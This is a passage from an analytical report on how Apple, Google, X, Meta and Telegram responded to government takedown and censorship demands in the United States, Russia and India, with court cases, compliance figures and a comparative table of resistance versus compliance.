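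A risk to officers would be a legitimate reason to restrict some information, since an app that shows where officers are at this moment could help someone attack them. The argument is much weaker for Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE's activities that did not track officers. Apple removed it within days of removing ICEBlock. Apple had reviewed and approved Eyes Up a month earlier but now said it broke a rule against "mean-spirited" content, according to *Rosado et al v. Bondi et al*, a page by FIRE, the free speech group that represents the app's developer.

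Apple had removed similar apps before ICEBlock. Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, recalls that in 2011 a group of Democratic senators asked the company to remove apps that warned drivers about drink-driving checkpoints. Apple at first defended the apps as good for public safety, but banned them after senators pressed it at a hearing. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap Live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. HKmap Live was still available as a website, but ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so its removal stopped anyone new from getting it.

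Tsai concludes that Apple will defend its customers' privacy, within limits, but generally removes apps that governments dislike. Apple's record supports him, since it fought a judge's order to help the FBI in 2016 but removed ICEBlock in 2025 after a request made without a court order. One reason may be that the FBI wanted Apple to weaken its own product, while ICEBlock was a small outside developer's app. Defending it would have meant a dispute with the administration for little commercial benefit.

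Apple's count of removals on government demand also omits ICEBlock. The 39 removals it reports for the United States in 2025 were all apps from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, whose apps a federal law briefly barred from American app stores. Apple presented the removal of ICEBlock as its own decision about safety, so someone relying on the transparency report would not know that the government had asked for it. If Apple treats informal requests in other countries the same way, its figures for those countries are also too low.

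ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials, but not Apple, in December 2025. He argued that the officials had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple and threatening to prosecute him. His lawyers quote Bondi's word "demanding" at the start of EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Aaron also says the threats made him give up plans for an Android version.

The government replied that its officials had only criticised the app and that Apple had its own reasons to remove it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Apple's statement about safety supports this argument, though Bondi's boast helps Aaron. Both sides had finished arguing over the government's motion to dismiss by late April 2026, but the docket showed no ruling by mid-November.

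The developer of Eyes Up has had more success in court. He sued in February 2026 with a woman whose Facebook group about ICE sightings Meta had disabled. In April a federal judge in Illinois found that they were likely to win, because officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Apple and Facebook could face prosecution if they refused. The judge granted an injunction against the officials and in August refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. In November the government agreed in a settlement to make the injunction permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

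This precedent should help Aaron, though it does not bind the judge in his case, who sits in Washington. Aaron has asked the court to stop officials from threatening Apple, so even if he wins, Apple could still keep ICEBlock out of its store.

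## Takedown orders in Russia, where staff and network access were at risk

Russia's orders to Apple were part of a wider campaign against foreign platforms. Between 2019 and 2021, the state gained new ways to punish companies that ignored its takedown orders. It raised fines, learned to slow down a single website nationwide, and passed a law requiring large foreign platforms to open local offices.

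### Fines, slow traffic and local offices

Google could once refuse Russian orders with few consequences. In the second half of 2011, it received fewer than ten removal requests from Russian courts and rejected them all, but complied with a third of the ten requests it received from the police and other agencies (The Moscow Times, 2012). In 2016, Russia sent Google more than 13,000 requests, over half of the worldwide total, and 85 per cent of them cited national security (The Moscow Times, 2017).

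In December 2020 Russia created offences that let Roskomnadzor seek heavy fines from platforms that ignored its orders (McGonagle, 2025, *Violation of Big Tech’s free speech rights by Russia*). Fines for defying the censors came to $120 million in one year, according to a *Washington Post* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown*.

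Small fixed fines mean little to a company of Google's size, but Moscow courts still impose them. The most recent was 3.8 million roubles on 2 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал Google на 3,8 млн рублей за неудаление информации* (2026). Fines based on turnover hurt more because they grow with the company's local business. Silicon UK's *Google Wins UK Injunction To Halt Russian Enforcement Of Judgements* reports that Google received the first such fine in Russia. In May 2022 bailiffs seized 7.7 billion roubles to collect it, about 2,000 times the December 2026 fine.

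Slowing traffic puts pressure on a company through its users. Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law made internet providers install filtering equipment that the state controls. Before that, providers themselves blocked the sites on an official, public blacklist. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) reports that the new equipment lets Roskomnadzor block or slow a service centrally without listing it.

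Twitter became the first acknowledged target of a deliberate slowdown in March 2021, after Roskomnadzor accused it of leaving up banned content. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) reports that researchers tested the connection from eight places in Russia and found it slowed to about 130 to 150 kilobits per second in seven of them. At that speed a two-megabyte photo takes about two minutes to load. Roskomnadzor continued the slowdown on mobile networks even after saying in May that Twitter had deleted most of the material.

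The local office law followed on 1 July 2021. It applied to foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia. From January 2022 their owners had to open a Russian branch or legal entity, register an account with Roskomnadzor and add a feedback form for Russian users, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022). Penalties ranged from a ban on advertising to a complete block. *Foreign Tech Platforms' "Onshoring" Legislation* (2021), by the consultancy Kesarev, traces much of the law to a Turkish one from 2020. In November 2021 Roskomnadzor named 13 companies that had to comply, including Google, Apple, Twitter and TikTok.

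The bill's sponsors argued that foreign sites could otherwise stay formally outside Russian jurisdiction. Critics called it a "hostage-taking" law because local employees would answer for decisions made at headquarters. Yahoo had chosen to put staff in Beijing, but under the Russian law large platforms could not lawfully serve the country entirely from abroad. Google and Apple already had employees in Moscow, and officials threatened them before the new requirement took effect.

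### The Navalny voting app

The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was in prison during the parliamentary election of 17 to 19 September 2021. His team's app told supporters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia, a strategy the team called Smart Voting. Most of the candidates the team endorsed were Communists.

Roskomnadzor first ordered Apple and Google to make the app unavailable in Russia on 19 August, citing its links to Navalny's outlawed Anti-Corruption Foundation, according to Meduza (2021). The companies kept it in their stores for four more weeks. Russia's foreign ministry accused Washington of being behind their refusal and summoned the US ambassador.

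On 16 September, the day before voting began, representatives of both companies attended a meeting at the upper house of parliament. A deputy head of Roskomnadzor said the representatives could not explain what their companies would do about the app, and warned of fines, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Vasily Piskarev, who chaired a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges.

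Officials had also threatened individual employees in private. The *Washington Post* reported that agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents came to her room and told her time was running out. Company officials believed the agents were from the FSB, the Russian security service. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. Sources told the *New York Times* that the authorities had named specific Google employees they would prosecute.

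Apple and Google removed the app on 17 September, as voting began. A person close to Google told Bloomberg that the company acted because officials had threatened to imprison its staff (Fortune, 2021). The accounts of the threats come from unnamed people, and neither company publicly confirmed them at the time. But the timing supports them, because both companies had resisted a formal order for four weeks and then gave in within hours of the reported visits.

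The order to remove Navalny's app had little justification under the human rights test, since the app recommended legal candidates. Navalny accused Apple and Google of becoming Putin's "accomplices". The Smart Voting bot on Telegram, an automated account that gave the same recommendations, also disappeared during the election. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said app developers have to follow the two companies' rules, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia*. United Russia won 198 of the 225 seats elected by district, but nobody can tell how many seats the removals affected.

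It would be harsh to blame the companies for protecting their employees that day, but they had known since August that a confrontation was coming and could have offered to move exposed staff abroad before the election. Moving would have been difficult for people with families in Moscow, but a hotel was unlikely to protect them from the security services.

The two companies later acted differently. Apple had turned off Private Relay, which hides a user's internet address, in Russia around the time it removed the app, and the feature was still unavailable there in March 2022. Apple kept employees in the country and had begun setting up iPhones sold there to promote Kremlin-backed social media companies. It also removed the Navalny foundation's app for the 2024 election, which randomly picked one of Putin's three opponents for the user to vote for.

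Google refused to block Navalny's YouTube channel. During the 2024 presidential election, it received 71 requests to remove a video about "Noon against Putin", a protest in which voters went to polling stations at midday. The New Times' *Russian authorities in 2024 demanded Google remove a record 784,000 pieces* (2025) reports that Google refused these requests because the material was of public interest. Its Russian subsidiary was bankrupt by then, so officials had much less to threaten.

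### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and within three weeks had blocked three of the largest American social networks. It slowed Twitter on 1 March, accusing the company of spreading false information about the war, and blocked the site on 4 March. It blocked Facebook the same day, after Meta restricted four Russian state media accounts. A week later the regulator Roskomnadzor announced a block on Instagram because Meta had decided to allow some calls for violence against Russian forces. Russia also designated Meta an "extremist organisation".

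Companies that left Russia still faced some risk to their staff. Russia later charged Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, with extremism and abetting terrorism. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warned that Russian agents might abduct a wanted technology executive from a third country.

YouTube, WhatsApp, Telegram, and Apple's and Google's app stores remained available. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who investigates the security services, was alarmed when Western technology companies began to cut ties with Russia. He argued in an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado that their platforms were the only space Russians had to talk about the war.

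Google's Russian business collapsed anyway, partly because of a dispute over its suspension of the YouTube and Gmail accounts of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under Western sanctions. A Russian court ordered Google to restore the accounts and set a daily fine that would double every week until it did, growing more than a thousandfold in ten weeks.

In March 2022 a bailiff seized the subsidiary's bank account to collect the money owed to Tsargrad. More than 20 similar claims followed, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June. A Moscow court declared it bankrupt in October 2023 and stopped the penalties from growing. They had reached 91.5 quintillion roubles by then, according to OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group.

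Nobody could pay such a sum, but the bankruptcy of Google's Russian subsidiary gave Russia a way to pursue Google's money abroad. In France, the subsidiary's insolvency administrator obtained a freeze on Google's shares in its French company while seeking about €110 million in dividends, according to Noerr's *Enforcement of Russian judgments poses threat to Western companies* (2025). A company with few assets left in a host state is still exposed if courts elsewhere will help enforce that state's judgments.

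On 8 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by fining it for leaving up political videos, and again by trying to force it to host Tsargrad. None of the disputed videos contained hate speech or incitement to violence, and the Russian courts had presumed that departing from the official account of events was dangerous. The ruling had little immediate effect. Russia had left the European human rights convention in 2022, and on the day of the judgment a Russian court fined Google another 7.6 million roubles.

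### Google's removals and the slowing of YouTube

Google kept processing Russian removal requests throughout these disputes. It refused most of the record number it received in the first half of 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Reveals Surge in Questionable Removal Requests From Russian Government*. OVD-Info reports that Google complied with 54 per cent of requests in 2023. Google seems to have become more compliant, but the mix of requests may also have changed.

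Russia wanted 784,000 items removed in 2024, almost double the 393,700 in 2021. About 95 per cent of the 2024 items were links in search results, and 39,200 were YouTube videos. The New Times lists national security, copyright, drugs and suicide as reasons, but these account for only about 46,000 items, so it is hard to tell how much of the total was political.

The Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda estimates in Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship* that Google removed 53 to 61 per cent of the links Russia asked it to delist from search results. The blogging site Tumblr complied with 76 per cent of 97 Russian demands in the first half of 2025, according to its owner, Automattic.

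These rates, like Google's 2 per cent estimate for China, do not measure how important the removed items were. In May 2024 YouTube blocked videos about avoiding conscription, including some from a group called Conscript's School.

Two months later Russia began to slow YouTube, which had more than 95 million monthly users there. Officials mostly blamed faults in Google's equipment, but Google denied this and independent experts traced the slowdown to the state's filtering equipment. In December Roskomnadzor said violations of Russian law and "disrespect towards Russia" were grounds for measures against YouTube. As long as officials denied responsibility, Google had no order to appeal.

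Despite the restrictions, YouTube's daily reach in Russia grew by 4 per cent between January and May 2026, to 22.4 million people, according to CNews' *Аудитория YouTube в России продолжает расти, несмотря на «замедления»* (2026). Many of them were presumably using VPNs. But by some estimates about half of Russians do not know how to use a VPN, so the restrictions still keep many people away.

### Pavel Durov at VKontakte and Telegram

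Before Telegram, Durov had faced these demands at VKontakte, the Russian social network he founded, now known as VK. In April 2014 he said publicly that he had refused to give the FSB data about the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups or to close a group that supported Navalny. He lost his job as chief executive that month and left Russia. CEPA describes this as a government takeover that forced him into exile.

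VKontakte was a Russian company, so it had no foreign headquarters to refer the decision to, and the Russian state could change who ran it. Durov's refusal therefore protected its users only while he was in charge.

Telegram was harder to control because Durov ran it from abroad. In April 2018 Russia began to block it after it refused to give the FSB the keys to users' messages. Telegram kept moving to new internet addresses, and Roskomnadzor disrupted many unrelated sites while trying to block them. The authorities gave up trying to block Telegram in 2020.

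According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Telegram then became Russian officials' favourite messaging app, which led to rumours that Durov had struck a deal with the FSB. Nobody has proved that he did, and officials had reason to abandon the block without a deal because it was failing.

Telegram's position weakened in 2025, when VK, Durov's former company, launched MAX, a state-promoted messaging app intended to replace Telegram. Roskomnadzor blocked calls on Telegram in August 2025 and confirmed in February 2026 that it was slowing the app. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that a Moscow court fined Telegram 35 million roubles in March for failing to remove banned content.

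This time the block worked much better, probably because of the filtering equipment Russia had installed since 2019. According to OSW (2026), a report from a Polish research centre, only 5 per cent of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded in early April. Durov said that more than 50 million Russians still used it every day through VPNs. He has an interest in reporting a high number, but the figure is possible given OSW's estimate that at least 40 per cent of Russians use VPNs.

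In July 2026 the FSB then charged Durov himself in absentia with aiding terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Two days later Russia announced that it had designated him a "terrorist" and "extremist".

### What compliance bought

Roskomsvoboda argues that compliance did not protect companies from being blocked, and that Russia mainly blocks a service when a domestic substitute is available.

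| Service | How the company answered orders | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | Removed material in 2021, but complied little during the war | Slowed it in 2021, blocked it in March 2022 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Restricted over 1,700 items in early 2022, but refused wider censorship of the war | Blocked both in March 2022 |
| YouTube | Removed some material, but refused many political orders | Slowed it from July 2024 |
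| Telegram | Refused to hand over keys, but dropped the voting bot in 2021 | Blocked it from 2018 to 2020 and again in 2026 |
| Apple's App Store | Removed many apps, including news and VPN apps | Left it open |
| Google Play | Kept most VPN apps | Left it open |

The app stores are good evidence for Roskomsvoboda's view. Apple and Google responded differently to orders to remove VPN apps, yet Russia left both stores open, perhaps because it had no adequate replacement for either. Russia also blocked Apple's video-calling service, FaceTime, in December 2025, even though Apple had complied with the orders.

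The best defense of partial compliance is that it kept information available for years. YouTube remained accessible in Russia more than two years longer than Facebook and Twitter, through the first part of the war, and Russians could watch independent journalists there without a VPN. That access was valuable even though it was temporary. Refusing every order might also have given officials an easy excuse to block the company sooner.

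But YouTube may have stayed open for reasons other than Google's compliance. Like Meta, Google had angered the authorities by banning state-owned Russian channels, and officials repeatedly threatened to block YouTube over the bans but held off. Roskomsvoboda's explanation fits this delay better, since Russian video sites needed time to become plausible alternatives and a sudden block would have angered tens of millions of viewers. If that explanation is right, Google could probably have refused more orders during those two years without losing YouTube any sooner.

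Removing the Navalny app is easier to explain as a bargain. The removal probably kept two people out of prison, and it gave the government what it wanted on the only three days when the app mattered.

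## Takedown orders in India, where platforms comply and sue

Indian officials, like Russian officials, have threatened foreign platforms with prosecution, but companies in India can challenge orders in court. Platforms also have more to lose in India, where Facebook, Instagram and YouTube each have more users than in any other country. Twitter, now X, has sued the Indian government twice over takedown orders. Judges dismissed both cases, and X carried out most of the government's requests while it fought the second case.

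### Two legal routes

The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives officials two main ways to make a platform remove a post.

Section 69A lets the central government order a platform to block content, but only for listed reasons such as national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. A committee of officials examines each request, and the government must make reasonable efforts to notify the platform or the person who posted the content, so that they can reply. In an emergency, the government can block content first and hear objections later. Disobeying an order carries up to seven years in prison.

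Section 79 contains India's safe harbour. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses this protection if it does not quickly remove a post after a government body notifies it that someone is using the post to break the law. This is legally the weaker power, because a platform that ignores a notice only becomes easier to sue or prosecute over that post, and it might still win in court. But a company that receives thousands of notices cannot easily tell which could lead to a criminal case against its staff, so it has good reason to treat them all as orders.

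The central government issues Section 69A orders after a committee has reviewed them. State governments and local police can send Section 79 notices for a much wider range of alleged offences, without a committee review and without having to hear the user first.

The journalist Sachin Gupta received two such notices through X in 2026. One concerned his video of Hindu pilgrims blocking the highway from Delhi to Haridwar. The police said the video promoted violence. Gupta told Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that police inspectors had sent both notices without their superiors' knowledge. Since November 2025, a far more senior officer has had to authorise police notices, so the inspectors may have broken the rules.

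In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court upheld Section 69A because of its limited grounds and its safeguards. The court narrowed Section 79(3)(b) so that platforms would not have to judge every complaint from the public. X reads the ruling as allowing officials to block content only through Section 69A or a court. The government has some basis for disagreeing, since the ruling also mentions government notifications under Section 79.

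### Twitter and the farmers' protests

Twitter's first dispute was over Section 69A. At the end of January 2021, during mass farmer protests against new agricultural laws, the government ordered Twitter to block about 250 posts and accounts. Some had used a hashtag accusing Prime Minister Narendra Modi of planning a genocide of farmers. The list also included the news magazine *The Caravan* and a group that spoke for the protesters.

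Twitter hid the accounts in India on 1 February but restored them within hours, telling officials the posts were newsworthy and legitimate speech. The government threatened it with prosecution and sent a second list of almost 1,200 accounts, which it linked to Pakistan or to Sikh separatists. By 10 February Twitter had acted against more than 500 accounts. It suspended some permanently and hid others only in India, including some it had earlier restored. It said it would not block journalists, news organisations, activists or politicians, because it believed this would violate their rights under Indian law.

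In May 2021 Twitter labelled a post by a spokesman for the ruling party as "manipulated media". The Delhi police then visited the company's offices, which were empty because of the pandemic. The police said they had come to deliver a notice, while Twitter complained of intimidation. A month later police in Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter's Indian business because users had posted a video of an attack on an elderly Muslim man. New rules that year also required large platforms to appoint a compliance officer who lived in India and could face prosecution, much as Russia's local office law did.

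Twitter sued in the Karnataka High Court in July 2022, after the government gave it a final deadline to comply with earlier orders. It challenged the orders against only 39 of the well over a thousand posts and accounts that the government had told it to block since February 2021. It argued that the orders lacked proper reasons, that the government had not notified the users, and that blocking a whole account was excessive when only some posts were unlawful.

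Justice Krishna Dixit dismissed Twitter's case on 30 June 2023 and ordered the company to pay costs of 5 million rupees, about $61,000. He held that Section 69A allows the government to block whole accounts. He also criticised Twitter for failing to comply for more than a year and then coming to court without explaining the delay. Twitter appealed. The sum was trivial for the company, but the ruling showed that an Indian judge may be less sympathetic to a platform that disobeys an order before challenging it.

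Two weeks before the judgment, Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, said on the YouTube programme *Breaking Points* that Indian officials had threatened to shut Twitter down in the country, close its offices and raid its employees' homes. He said they had carried out the raids. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, called this "an outright lie". He said that Twitter had repeatedly broken Indian law under Dorsey, and that nobody had gone to jail.

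Dorsey's general account of the threats is credible, since the government had openly warned Twitter of prosecution under a law that allows prison sentences. Officials could have threatened jail even though nobody was jailed. His claim about raids on homes has much less support. The well-documented police visit was to empty offices, and Dorsey gave no details of any other.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following April, he told the BBC that the company would obey Indian law rather than let its staff go to prison. When farmers protested again in February 2024, X hid the accounts and posts that the government listed, but only in India, and announced that it disagreed with the orders. This was less resistance than in 2021, when Twitter temporarily restored the accounts it had been ordered to block.

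### X's case against the Sahyog portal

The second lawsuit was about Section 79. In 2024 India's home ministry launched Sahyog ("cooperation"), an online portal through which ministries and police forces send removal notices to platforms. According to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, the portal followed a Delhi High Court order on the need to reduce platforms' delays in responding to such requests.

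In March 2025 X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals and that the Sahyog portal is unconstitutional. It argued that the government had built a "parallel mechanism" of censorship without the safeguards of Section 69A. According to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, X also asked the court to protect its staff from coercion over its refusal to join the portal.

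The government presented Sahyog as an administrative tool for enforcing an existing law. It argued that safe harbour is a benefit, and that under the section granting it, platforms lose it if they leave unlawful content up. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta added that the number of internet users in India had nearly quadrupled since *Shreya Singhal*, and that the officers who send notices have legal duties and do not act on a whim.

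Much of this is reasonable. A fraudulent investment ad can cost people their savings within hours, and the grounds in Section 69A do not obviously cover ordinary fraud. If X won completely, the police might need a court order for each ad until Parliament changed the law.

But the argument does not settle who should decide whether a post is unlawful. X had accepted that the government could block content under Section 69A, where a committee checks the request. The government's examples also weaken its assurance that officers act only against unlawful material. According to SFLC.in's summary of the arguments, those examples include "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". Preventing either is not a legitimate aim under the human rights test, and a video of a flooded hospital could easily fall under the second.

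Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment. He called the portal "an instrument of public good", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. He declined to apply *Shreya Singhal* because that ruling relied partly on an American precedent and concerned earlier rules. He also wrote that "Law cannot be honoured in one jurisdiction and flouted in another", pointing out that X obeys the Take It Down Act in the United States.

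SFLC.in objects that the American law covers only intimate images shared without consent, and that a single federal agency enforces it. It also argues that only the rules have changed since 2015, not the sections of the act that the Supreme Court interpreted. Mehta told the court that the government was considering asking the Supreme Court to review *Shreya Singhal*, which suggests that the government itself saw the decision as an obstacle.

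The holding with the widest effect was that X, an American company, could not claim freedom of speech at all. Article 19 of India's constitution protects only citizens, unlike Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The same reasoning would apply to foreign AI companies, and Indian officials have already made demands about Google's Gemini and X's sister product Grok.

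JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the court's reasoning weak because foreign companies can still rely on Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law and forbids arbitrary state action. X had made that argument too. DIGIPUB, an association of 92 digital news publishers, had joined the case on X's side, and its members could claim the speech rights that X could not. SFLC.in says the court failed to address DIGIPUB's main points.

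X said it would appeal, and complained that the ruling let "millions of police officers" issue arbitrary orders. X exaggerated, because only designated officers may send notices. X filed the appeal on 14 November (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*). The High Court did not ask for the government's response until March 2026.

Then the government asked the Supreme Court to take over the litigation. According to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, on 22 July 2026 the court suspended four cases while it considered the request: the appeals by X and DIGIPUB and two challenges in Bombay, one by the comedian Kunal Kamra. Because of the Bombay cases, the portal could still face a challenge based on citizens' speech rights even if X cannot bring one.

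Meanwhile, the Gujarat High Court had directed X to join the portal in a case about AI-generated deepfakes. On 14 August, X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). By 12 September, the Supreme Court had suspended the Gujarat case as well, Roy reported in *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*.

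X's appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026. The Supreme Court has shown some interest in expanding the Sahyog portal. In October, in a case about child abuse material, it said it expected Sahyog to do much more than it yet could, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The remark doesn't show how the court will rule on political posts, but it makes the court look less likely to abolish the portal.

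### X's compliance figures

In its appeal, X said it had received 29,118 government requests to remove content from January to June 2025 and carried out 26,641 of them, a compliance rate of 91.49 per cent. According to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*, X argued that these figures contradicted the judge's ruling and showed that it had substantially followed official directions.

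X thus presented itself in court as a company that obeyed orders but objected to the procedure. It had good reason to, because Twitter's disobedience had counted against it in the 2023 ruling. X carried out more than nine in ten requests during the six months, which included the weeks when it was preparing and filing its petition.

Like Google's rates in Russia, the figure does not show how much political speech X removed, or what was in the 2,477 requests (about 14 a day) that X did not carry out. X resisted more than the percentage suggests if those requests were the most clearly political ones, but hardly at all if they were mostly duplicates or dead links.

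The portal may also matter less than its publicity suggests. SFLC.in learned through a freedom of information request that officials had sent only 179 requests through Sahyog, to 9 of the 66 companies then registered. The figure probably covers a different period from X's, but the gap is so large that most requests to X must have arrived by other means. A ruling against the portal alone would therefore achieve little if officers could still email the same notices.

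For users, the main weakness of fighting censorship in court is the delay. By early December 2026, X had been in court for almost 21 months. If it kept complying with requests at its early 2025 rate, it would have complied with more than 90,000 in that time. If X wins, it might be able to restore some of the posts it took down, but a post about a protest or a vote loses most of its value within days.

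The lawsuit still made the government defend its reading of Section 79 in public and led X to disclose figures that help outsiders judge both sides, which quiet compliance would not have done. If X eventually wins, the ruling would help people on every platform, including those whose owners never objected. X gives up fairly little by suing, because it keeps its Indian business in the meantime. In Brazil in 2024, by contrast, it defied court orders and lost access to the market for several weeks.

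### The three-hour deadline

In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content after a court order or government notice, which made it harder for them to examine requests. The same rules required labels on AI-generated material.

A short deadline makes sense for some content. A fake video of a riot can start a real riot within an afternoon, and 36 hours is a long time to leave a scam online. But the rule also covers criticism of the government if an officer says it is unlawful.

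Technology companies objected that three hours was too little time to check whether a notice was valid. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, warned that the rule would prevent meaningful human review and push platforms towards automatic removal.

X's figures show that it received about 160 requests a day in early 2025, or 20 in an average three-hour period. If a lawyer needed an hour to review each one, X would need about seven lawyers working at all times. A large company could afford that, though requests probably arrive in bursts during protests and elections, when careful review matters most. A small platform might have no lawyer on duty when a notice arrives.

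More staff would not solve the whole problem. A company that doubts a notice may need to ask the police which law the post broke, hear from the user or go to a judge, and it can rarely do any of this in three hours. The Global Network Initiative advises companies to ask for the legal basis and read demands narrowly, but this is of little use if the deadline passes before the officer replies. The company can remove the post first and review it later, but by then it has little to gain from restoring it and may lose its safe harbour if it does.

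### How Meta and Google responded

Meta's content restrictions in India rose sharply after the change. It restricted 28,000 items in the first half of 2025, 41,400 in the second half and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, according to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*. The 2026 figure was 131 times that of the previous six months. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026).

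Meta's new total averages about 30,000 items a day, or one every three seconds, far more than people could review individually. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) found that Meta was restricting content without waiting for government orders. *आलोचनात्मक पोस्ट, छात्र प्रदर्शन और नए आईटी नियम* (Rajput, 2026) links the rise to the three-hour deadline and to police powers under the amended rules. The timing fits this explanation, and a company that expects a notice for a certain kind of post can avoid the deadline by removing such posts first.

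Some of this is probably over-compliance, but the total does not show how much. A platform that knows a post is illegal may have a duty to remove it without an order, and many of the 5.44 million items could be scams. The government says that most takedowns in the last two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children, but SFLC.in found that most of the content platforms took down after a large youth protest in 2026 was political. Both could be right, because the government's claim covers two years and SFLC.in's covers a much shorter period of unrest.

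The unrest involved the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement that began on Instagram in May 2026 after India's chief justice called unemployed young people cockroaches. Its account gained more than 24 million followers, and its protests helped force out the education minister in July. A few days before he resigned, the account became temporarily unavailable in India. Meta's figures run only through June, so they do not include that restriction.

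Meta also seems to tell users less than X does about why their posts are restricted. When X hid a satirical post by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy around the start of December, it told him that the request came from the technology ministry. Raman Kumar, who makes political videos on Instagram, told Surya and Usmani that Meta had restricted one of them without clearly explaining why or saying who had asked. These are only two cases, but the difference matters because users who do not know which authority complained cannot easily challenge the restriction.

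Google has mostly complied with Indian orders against political content and has not brought a challenge as broad as X's. In February 2021, YouTube hid two popular Punjabi songs about the farmers' protests from viewers in India after a legal complaint from the government. In January 2023, YouTube and Twitter, by then under Musk, blocked copies of a BBC documentary about Modi's role during the 2002 riots in Gujarat. Google went to court in 2021, mainly to argue that the new rules for social media should not apply to its search engine.

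Meta has fought harder over encryption than over posts. In 2021 its messaging service WhatsApp sued over a rule requiring it to identify the first sender of a message, saying it would have to break its encryption to comply. Its lawyer told the Delhi High Court in April 2024 that WhatsApp would leave India rather than break encryption. Meta has made no such threat over the removal of users' posts.

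## What separates resistance from compliance across the cases

Apple fought an order in California in 2016 and obeyed one in China the next year. X carried out most of the Indian government's requests while suing over them, but in Brazil it defied a court until it lost access to the market. A company's general attitude to censorship therefore cannot fully explain whether it resists or complies.

| Case and demand | Revenue at stake | Staff within reach | Independent courts | Public at the time | Able to comply | Answer | Outcome |
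|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, China, 2004: identify a user | Its Chinese business | Yes | No | No | Yes | Complied | Shi Tao went to prison |
| Yahoo, United States, 2007: hand over messages without individual warrants | Threatened fine of $250,000 a day | Yes | Yes, but secret | No | Yes | Refused and went to court | Lost, then complied |
| Google, China, 2010: censor search | A small part of its business | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Stopped censoring | Lost most users |
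| Apple, United States, 2016: write software to weaken an iPhone | Little directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new software | Refused and went to court | FBI got in without Apple |
| Wikipedia, Turkey, 2017: remove material from two articles | None | No | Yes, but slow | Yes | Yes | Refused and went to court | Blocked until 2020, then restored |
| Apple, China, 2017: remove VPN apps | Very large sales, and most iPhone production | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Complied | Users lost the apps |
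| Apple and Google, Russia, 2021: remove the Navalny app | Their Russian business | Yes, and threatened | No | The order, but not the threats | Yes | Refused for four weeks, then complied | App gone during the vote |
| X, Brazil, 2024: block accounts, name a representative | 22 million users | No, after it closed its office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused, then complied | Blocked for 39 days |
| X, India, 2025: remove posts | A large market | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly complied, and sued | Lost at first, appeal pending |
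| Apple, Britain, 2025: keep the ability to decrypt data | Its British business | Yes | Yes | Only through a leak | Yes | Withdrew a feature and sued | Undecided |

Technical ability cannot explain the differences between these cases, because every company could have complied. Technical ability matters more when a company has designed a product so that only its users hold the keys. Publicity does not separate the cases well either. Yahoo resisted in secret in 2007, Apple resisted in public in 2016, and Apple also complied in public when it removed VPN apps in China.

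### Revenue at stake

If leverage decides whether companies comply, they should obey more readily where they have more to lose. Apple's record in the United States and China seems to fit, since Apple had far more to lose by refusing in China. But China also lacked independent courts, so comparing the two countries cannot show whether leverage or the courts mattered more.

The demands also differed, which may matter, since Apple removed ICEBlock in the United States without a court order. The FBI case is more comparable to Apple's 2018 decision to store Chinese customers' iCloud keys in China, because both concerned the security of customers' data. Apple gave way in China on that too, so the kind of demand probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

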